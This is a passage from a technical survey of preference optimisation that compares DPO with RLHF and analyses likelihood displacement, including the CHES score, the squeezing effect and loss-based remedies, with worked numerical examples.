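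Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove a more general result in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Among the implicit rewards that the network can express, DPO selects the one whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the network can express $r^*$, the divergence is zero and DPO finds the RLHF policy. Otherwise, the policy it finds depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

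The claim that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy needs a reward defined independently of the policy. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so showing that DPO's policy is optimal for some reward would mean little.

### Preferences that no single reward explains

Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference implies a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model predicts that 88% of people prefer A to C. If the true figure is 73%, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though people rank the responses consistently.

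Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a general test. Let $f(y_1,y_2)$ be the log-odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the log-odds are differences between rewards, they cancel around any triangle of responses:

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

In the example, the sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Wills and colleagues call the average square of this sum over random triples the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. A larger network can't remove the error, because the error comes from giving each response a single score.

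RLHF's reward model has the same limitation. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards predict preferences of 66%, 66% and 80% instead of 73% each. A reward model with enough capacity would learn these rewards, and so would DPO. The two methods would reach the same policy, but the preferences it implies would be wrong. The first premise is therefore needed for the policy to reflect people's preferences, but not for DPO and RLHF to reach the same policy.

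Disagreement between annotators can make the problem worse. For example, the annotators might form three equally large groups whose members almost always follow their group's ranking. The first group ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. About two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scalar reward gives all three responses the same score, so both RLHF and DPO leave the reference model unchanged even though every annotator has strong preferences.

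Even with two responses, a scalar reward hides information. An even split between A and B could mean that nobody cares or that two equal groups strongly disagree. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result showing that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the underlying mixture of preferences. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses and a method that models different types of annotator.

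RLHF and DPO can also both amplify a majority preference, because they share the same objective. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward gap is 0.41. Starting from a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy chooses A 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it chooses A 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer B almost never get it.

Nash learning from human feedback does not use a scalar reward. According to Raheja and Pochhi, it trains toward a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. In the three-group example, that policy gives each response a third of the time. The method handles circular preferences but still produces one policy for everybody.

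### A reference model that opposes the labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under a further condition. In every preference pair, the optimal RLHF policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The formula for the optimal policy gives

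$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model strongly favours the dispreferred response, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ can be so negative that the reward doesn't make up for it.

Suppose the reference policy produces the preferred response once for every 99 times it produces the other, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta = 1$. People choose the preferred response 73% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by $e$, which raises them from 1/99 to 2.72/99. When it produces one of these two responses, it produces the preferred one only 2.7% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier would be about 22,000 and it would produce the preferred one 99.6% of the time.

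DPO gives the same 2.7% at $\beta = 1$ because its loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which again multiplies the reference odds by $e$. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also favours the dispreferred response in such cases, but call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. DPO makes the same trade-off, and the fault lies in the objective the two methods share, which heavily penalises the policy for moving away from a badly wrong reference model.

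The proof that DPO and RLHF reach different policies has a gap. It starts from the RLHF-optimal policy and shows that slightly increasing the margin lowers the DPO loss, but it counts only the labels that favour one response. In the example, 27% of labels should favour the other response. With those labels included, raising the margin from 1 to 1.2 increases the average loss from 0.582 to 0.586. The proof therefore holds only when the labels are unanimous, which is the problem that Azar and colleagues identified, and does not show that a poor reference model breaks the equivalence.

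A policy can have a positive margin and still give the dispreferred response a higher probability than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, with $\beta = 0.1$ and estimated that the optimal policy would do this on 45.5% of pairs.

That percentage is hard to interpret. The reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of about 47, and some of that spread probably comes from differences in length, so the policy doesn't necessarily have bad preferences on all these pairs. The average reward correction was only 0.20, which at $\beta = 0.1$ implies a reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means people are split 50.5% to 49.5%. The reward scores were probably on a different scale from Bradley-Terry rewards, so the estimate may be too high.

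Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which unfortunately shares the abbreviation CPO with Contrastive Preference Optimization. They add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a larger $\delta$, and derive the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \gamma\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the constraint. The subtracted amount is larger for responses that the reference model considers unlikely, so these pairs have more influence on training. With complete responses, though, the amount would be enormous. A log-probability of −42 gives a reciprocal of about $10^{18}$, so a working implementation presumably rescales the probabilities.

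To test the method, the team damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then trained on the remaining pairs with the labels unchanged. The last two columns give length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
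| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

With the undamaged model, the gap was much smaller, 26.6 compared with 25.1 for DPO, although a different judge scored those runs. The constraint seems to help when the reference model is poor. The comparison had no RLHF run, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would have recovered better than DPO from the damaged model. The constraint also deliberately changes the objective. A strong enough $\gamma$ makes the policy favour the response labelled as better in every training pair, even when the label is wrong.

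### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real language model has far fewer weights than possible responses, so changing the probability of one response usually changes others too. Gopalan and colleagues show that, because of this, DPO can leave a model worse than it was before DPO training, even with exact optimisation and unlimited preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

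The example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable weight $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The policy can make A more likely relative to C only by making B, the best response, less likely.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
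| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare A with C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare A with B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |

When A–C pairs dominate, DPO matches people's 73% preference for A over C almost perfectly, but at B's expense. When all three pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the right direction. RLHF doesn't depend on the proportions of pairs if its reward model has learned the true rewards, because the policy stage uses the average reward over all three responses.

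The example proves the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how much the failure affects a network with billions of weights, which has far more ways to raise A without lowering B. The problem may be more serious with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights.

To reduce the problem, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $a(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each training response. The logistic loss then uses $m + a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)$. A penalty keeps the added numbers from representing reward differences that the policy could act on:

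$$\lambda\,\Big\|\,\text{average of } a(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\Big\|^2$$

In the example, the rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0). The policy can express the first part by lowering $\theta$, and the added numbers absorb the second, which favours A and B equally over C and which the policy can't express. The result therefore doesn't depend on which pairs dominate. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO would reach the policy in the last row of the table, which is better than the reference but worse than RLHF's. The method relies on an approximation that becomes accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model.

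Gopalan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. They didn't test RLHF, so AuxDPO's higher accuracy doesn't show that it came closer to the RLHF policy. The earlier comparisons with equal tuning are also a reason to be cautious about any large advantage for a new loss.

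### When the reward model is the weaker model

RLHF's advantage in this example depends on an accurate reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF and DPO when either the reward model or the policy has limited capacity. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure performance by the KL-penalised objective under the true reward.

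| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

In the top right cell, RLHF loses information when it fits the reward model and can't recover it later. DPO avoids that loss because it fits the policy directly to the labels. RLHF could lose information this way when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as it was in InstructGPT.

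In the bottom left cell, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may be worse. Online DPO repeats the training on new responses from the current policy. Shi and colleagues also constructed a case where online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling rule designed to make it behave like RLHF.

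The bottom right cell probably describes most real training, since neither model is perfect. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy can imply, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward and reach the same policy. In that case, online DPO can outperform both. A reward model that starts as a copy of the SFT model resembles the policy, but because its output layer is different, the two don't represent exactly the same set of rewards.

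A reward may still be easier to represent than the policy that maximises it. Shi and colleagues cite *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), by Swamy and colleagues, for the idea that this reflects a gap between generation and verification. For instance, checking a mathematical proof can be much easier than writing one. Where such a gap exists, it favours RLHF, whose first stage only has to learn to judge answers.

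### Responses missing from the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO has an additional weakness on responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every policy RLHF can produce minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that RLHF can't produce.

The first half follows from DPO's derivation. If a reward function minimises the reward model's loss, its optimal policy has an implicit reward with the same differences between responses, so that policy also minimises the DPO loss. For the second half, Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

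| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. This loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is positive, so the remaining probability can go anywhere, including to $y_3$. RLHF can't move probability to $y_3$ because the reference model gives it none, which would make the KL penalty infinite.

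The example depends on that exact zero, which makes DPO's implicit reward for $y_3$ undefined because it would contain $\log(0.9/0)$. Language models calculate token probabilities with softmax, which never gives exactly zero, apart from rounding or deliberate masking.

If the reference probability of $y_3$ is one in a million, RLHF can reach the same bad policy. The training data show only that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, so they place no limit on the reward model's score for $y_3$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score about 1.5 points above that of $y_1$ would make the policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 optimal for RLHF. More generally, if every reference probability is positive, as in an ordinary language model, any policy that minimises the DPO loss has an implicit reward that minimises the reward model's loss, and the policy is the RLHF optimum for that reward. The two methods then have the same set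 of solutions, apart from the infinite rewards that unanimous labels require, so Xu and colleagues' proof of a proper subset fails.

A weaker version of their point holds. The preference data don't determine the probability of $y_3$ under either method, so the outcome depends on how the networks generalise. PPO has some protection because it generates responses during training. If the policy started to produce $y_3$ often, PPO would score those responses and apply the KL penalty to them. In the one-in-a-million example, the bad policy has a KL divergence of about 12 from the reference model, which gives a penalty of 1.2 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO never calculates this penalty. PPO's protection still depends on the reward model not overrating $y_3$ by too much.

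A policy that minimises the DPO loss isn't necessarily one that training would reach. Suppose the network could adjust each response's score separately before the softmax. DPO would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ alone. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ started with equal probabilities, the probability of $y_3$ would fall. But if the reference probabilities were 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the probability of $y_3$ would temporarily rise to about 0.11 because $y_2$ would lose so much. In a real network, shared weights can also change the score of $y_3$ directly.

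In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The experiment used eight prompts, eight possible responses and simple neural networks, and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. Although the experiment is tiny, it is better evidence for a practical problem than the theorem is, because it doesn't depend on a zero reference probability.

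Song and colleagues reached a similar theoretical conclusion about coverage in 2024. As Raheja and Pochhi describe the result, offline methods such as DPO need "global" coverage to guarantee the optimal policy, meaning that the source of the data must give reasonable probability to the responses of every policy that training might consider. Online reinforcement learning needs only "partial" coverage, which includes the responses of the optimal policy. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the difference to exploration, but exploring new responses helps only if the reward model can judge them.

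Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy. This restores one of PPO's protections without a separate reward model, but training has to generate text again. Coverage alone doesn't prevent DPO from ending up with a worse policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, this could happen even though the reference model gave each response a probability of one third.

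### Stopping before the minimum

The equivalence between RLHF and DPO applies to their optimal policies, but developers usually stop training before either method reaches its optimum. When the preference labels are unanimous, DPO has no finite optimum.

Suppose a pair has a true reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, so the optimal policy needs a log-ratio gap of 10. If DPO stopped with every pair at half its optimal gap, it would have reached the RLHF optimum for $\beta = 0.2$. In practice, some pairs approach their optimal gap faster than others, so the resulting policy generally isn't optimal for the true reward at any $\beta$. PPO also stops early, but it trains on responses that the current policy generates and follows a different path, so the two methods can produce different policies even when their optima are identical.

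*Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's link between reward and policy no longer holds under the constraints that any real training run imposes. It instead derives DPO from Gaussian estimation, so the justification doesn't depend on equivalence with RLHF.

Online DPO can follow RLHF's optimisation path more closely. Shi and colleagues prove that, with a suitable sampling rule, its gradient for each prompt approximates the gradient of RLHF's KL-penalised objective. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or when the implicit reward fits the true reward poorly, as it probably does early in training.

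### Learning from a limited number of labels

Even if both models could represent the optimum, one method might need more labels to find it. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features but only $k$ of the weights are nonzero. With $n$ labelled pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$. Fitting a reward model with few nonzero weights can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$.

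With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 preference pairs, the error bounds are 0.1 for DPO and about 0.0009 for the reward model, ignoring constants. A more practical estimator, which penalises the total size of the weights, has an error bound of about 0.03. The reward model can exploit the reward's simple structure, but DPO can hide that structure by converting rewards into policy log-ratios.

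This result proves that RLHF can learn from fewer labels, but not that ordinary RLHF does, because standard reward model training doesn't explicitly look for sparse solutions. Large neural networks may favour simple rewards even when training doesn't require them to, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

Wills and colleagues analyse DPO on finite samples but do not compare it with RLHF. They divide the difference between DPO's loss and the lowest possible loss into three parts, which come from the network's limited capacity, preferences that no scalar reward can explain, and the limited number of labels. More data reduces only the last part.

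They also connect the loss to a measure called contextual preference accuracy. For a given pair, the policy is correct if training has made the response that people prefer more likely relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. The measure averages this over pairs and people. If people split 73% to 27% on every pair, the highest possible accuracy is 73%. The shortfall from the maximum accuracy is at most

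$$\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

where the excess loss is the difference between the model's average loss and the lowest possible one. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than one percentage point, the excess loss must be below 0.00005. The bound can be very loose. In the first three-response example, where people preferred A to B, B to C and A to C 73% of the time each, the best scalar reward has an excess loss of about 0.011. The bound allows a shortfall of 15 percentage points, but the reward orders all three pairs correctly, so the actual shortfall is zero.

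Wills and colleagues caution that high accuracy on this measure doesn't guarantee better responses. When the reference model's odds of producing the preferred response over the dispreferred one were 1 to 99, the optimal policy raised them to 2.72 to 99. The measure counts that policy as correct on the pair, although the policy still produces the dispreferred response 97% of the time.

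## Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often makes preferred responses less probable, even though it is meant to do the opposite. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. During training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss.

The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Take the pair from the earlier worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose that training lowers both log-probabilities:

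| | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −42 | −45 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Dispreferred response | −47 | −60 | −13 | −1.3 |

The margin is 1, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Yet the preferred response is now about 20 times less likely than under the reference model.

Probabilities sum to 1, so when both responses lose probability, responses outside the pair must gain it. The exact text of a long response starts with almost no probability (about $6\times10^{-19}$ in this example), but its drop reflects changes at every token. If the preferred response has 20 tokens, a drop of 3 in its log-probability makes each token about 14% less likely on average, and other tokens gain that probability.

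### Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

Researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between training examples or tokens, and on the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested DPO on a problem too small for most of these explanations to apply. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

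| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Opposing or doubtful tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as a lower-case version or one with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. By that standard, the largest fall in the table was benign, but the smaller fall from "Sure" moved some probability to "No".

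The effect also appeared without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO. These results show that displacement can occur even with a small dataset and short responses. However, they are the worst points during training on hand-picked tokens, so they don't show how often displacement is this severe in ordinary training.

### How similar responses pull each other down

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A DPO step on one pair moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$. If the step is small, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

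$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;\propto\; \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \;\propto\; g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

An update changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities. The preferred response becomes less likely when the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the overlap is 1.5. The preferred log-probability falls by 0.5 units and the dispreferred one by 7.5, so the gap still widens by 7.

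A training step can make the preferred response less likely when the two responses are similar and the dispreferred one has the larger gradient. Similarity alone isn't enough. If the two gradients have the same length, their inner product can't exceed $\|g_w\|^2$, so a small step on that pair can't make the preferred response less likely. Identical responses, for example, have identical gradients, which cancel.

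Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the vectors a language model uses to compute its probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's score before the softmax is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair of single-token responses moves the hidden embedding towards the preferred token's unembedding and away from the dispreferred token's.

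In this example with invented numbers, the first coordinate of each token's vector measures how affirmative the token is, and the second measures how neutral its tone is. "Never" is a stronger negative than "No", so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives $(1, 1)$, which points towards "Yes". The table shows the effect of moving the hidden embedding by $(1, 1)$.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
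|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The model now favours "No" over "Never" by about 126 to 1, up from 17 to 1, so the preference loss has fallen. But the model usually answers "Yes". In a real model, training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes up the probability of the preferred token, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

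### The CHES score

In longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues combine them in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = S_w\cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

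This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients. If $S_w$ is $(3,1)$ and $S_l$ is $(4,2)$, the score is $14 - 10 = 4$, which predicts displacement. If $S_l$ is $(1,-2)$, the score is −9. In the theory, each product of embeddings has its own coefficient. The score simplifies this by setting every coefficient to 1, because most were positive in the models the team examined.

To test it, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost more of it as scores rose. The number of edits separating the two texts, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement. Neither did comparing only the final hidden embeddings.

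Hidden embeddings in current models mostly point in similar directions, so a longer dispreferred response usually has a higher CHES score. A normalised version corrects for this by dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second term by the square of the preferred response's length.

### A model trained to refuse

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in safety training. They took two models that already refused many harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

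| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often has to balance refusal with helpfulness, but here the only goal was refusal.

Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For these prompts, DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal relative to another, much as it had lowered "Never" relative to "No". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, but so did training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. Breaking ties at random made little difference, so the choice of reward model doesn't explain the result.

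The experiment used two models of at most 8 billion parameters and a narrow dataset, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal. But the setting is realistic, because developers often train a model further on its own responses after it has learned to refuse, and many of the resulting pairs will contain two refusals.

### The squeezing effect

DPO sometimes lowers the probability of nearly every response that researchers track, which similar embeddings don't explain. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes this drop to the softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The next table shows one training step of size 1 that makes token D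 less likely.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.957 |
| B | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.03 | +0.03 | 0.013 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

B and C lose more than half their probability even though training did not target them. If training had penalised A instead, B and C would have gained probability. The effect is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the model strongly favours another token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and suggest that it can make a model repeat the same phrases. It fits their finding that longer SFT before DPO makes the decline worse, since SFT concentrates the model's probabilities.

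DPO also pushes up the preferred response, which can cancel the squeezing. When both tokens follow identical text, the proportional terms cancel, and DPO directly changes only the scores of those two tokens. Squeezing therefore can't explain the experiments with "No" and "Never", where each response was a single token. In longer responses, it can occur after the two texts diverge.

The two accounts also differ on the effect of training a model on its own responses. Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when the current policy generates the responses, because it seldom produces text to which it assigns a very low probability. But in the refusal experiment, each model's refusal rate collapsed even though the model had generated its own training responses. On-policy data may reduce squeezing, but it can increase the number of near-identical pairs.

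Later work has found variants of this pattern. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that process images and text, and traces it to rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO gives pairs with such responses little weight, but often still too much, according to the paper. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes three effects: both responses become less likely, probability concentrates on a few outputs, and the probability of already unlikely responses falls especially steeply.

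### A loss with no fixed level

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, argue that studies of training dynamics overlook a flaw in the loss itself, which they call likelihood underdetermination. The loss determines the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses but not their level. SFT leaves example responses far more probable than random text, and further training tends to erode that advantage. Once the gap is large, the DPO gradient is too small to restore the lost probability.

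One analysis splits the DPO loss into a term that rewards responses for winning comparisons and a regulariser that keeps the policy near the reference model. The full regulariser compares every possible response with every other, but ordinary DPO computes it only for labelled pairs. Because DPO never compares labelled responses with the rest of the model's output, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses can rise or fall together.

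Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proving that the DPO loss also corresponds to a version of RLHF that penalises changes only to the probabilities of responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that version makes every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, less likely by a factor of at least 2.7. This factor arises because the KL penalty's formula for a single response, $t\log t$ with $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is lowest at $t = 1/e$ rather than at 1.

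These arguments show that displacement need not increase the loss, but not that training will produce displacement. Because the loss does not depend on the shared level, a rise in that level need not increase the loss either. The gradients and the softmax help explain why the level usually falls.

### Spillover between examples

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, look for the cause in the other pairs in the dataset. After one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as intended. A third response, similar in meaning to the preferred one, also became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. But after one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely.

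Kim and colleagues think that updating one response also changes the probabilities of responses with similar meanings. A preferred response can then become less likely because it resembles dispreferred responses elsewhere in the data. Their theorem on DPO updates doesn't establish this, since its formula includes only each response's effect on itself. Under that formula, a response becomes more likely whenever its share of wins in the data exceeds the share the model predicts. They use the effects between similar responses to explain why real models depart from the formula.

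The single-pair result is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding of displacement with one prompt. Kim and colleagues took one step on one example, and under the gradient condition, whether displacement occurs depends on the pair. Razin and colleagues also prove that extra examples can make the preferred response's likelihood fall further, most obviously when one prompt's preferred response is another's dispreferred response.

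### Filtering the data

If similar pairs cause displacement, developers can remove them. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Training on this subset with DPO raised both models' refusal rates instead of lowering them. Computing the scores requires one pass through the data before training, and the DPO loss stays the same.

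The drawback is that filtering discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The pairs with the highest CHES scores mostly contained two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer with a refusal classifier could probably remove many of them without computing CHES. The score may be more useful on data without such clear categories, though Razin and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves general instruction following.

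Better preference pairs can also prevent displacement. DPO did not cause it on a set of human-labeled SORRY-Bench responses from various models.

### Changing the loss

The other remedies keep the data and change the loss. The simplest, used in Contrastive Preference Optimization, adds an SFT term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. In the example at the start of this section, the preferred log-probability fell by 3 and the DPO loss fell by 0.38. With $\alpha$ above about 0.13, the SFT term would rise by more than the DPO loss fell, so the total loss would increase.

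Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the SFT term's gradient has constant weight, while the weight of DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT term pushes the preferred response up 20 times as hard as DPO does at the start of training, and 37 times as hard at a margin of 1. The model then mostly learns to imitate the preferred responses. For a 20-token response, averaging the SFT term over tokens would make the two terms push equally hard at the start.

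Adding an SFT term can protect against displacement, but it can also make a general-purpose model worse. In the refusal experiment, adding one prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rates more. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, putting ORPO's SFT term back into the preference stage sharply lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the policy only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model:

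$$-\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda\max(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))\big)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the displaced policy has a penalty of 1.5 and a loss of 0.97, which is higher than at the start of training. But the policy can offset the penalty by making the dispreferred response even less likely. If that response's log-probability falls from −60 to −80, the loss drops to 0.20. Cho and colleagues make the same objection.

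They propose Bounded-DPO, which limits how much the policy can gain by suppressing the dispreferred response. In the margin, it replaces that response's probability with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture probability can't fall below half the reference probability, so making the dispreferred response less likely adds at most 0.07 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$. For a single pair whose loss falls steadily, Cho and colleagues prove that the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability. The guarantee doesn't cover each pair in a larger dataset, where the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

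With the bound, nearly all of the margin must come from making the preferred response more likely, and for a single pair the loss is lowest when the policy gives that response a probability of 1. This makes Bounded-DPO more like SFT. Cho and colleagues report that Bounded-DPO outperforms DPO, DPOP and DPO with an SFT term.

DPO's gradient gives the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses coefficients of the same size, which weakens part of their case against DPO. They argue that the rejected term dominates because its derivative with respect to the response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But training adjusts the model's weights, and a response's probability changes more slowly with the weights as the probability shrinks, which cancels that growth.

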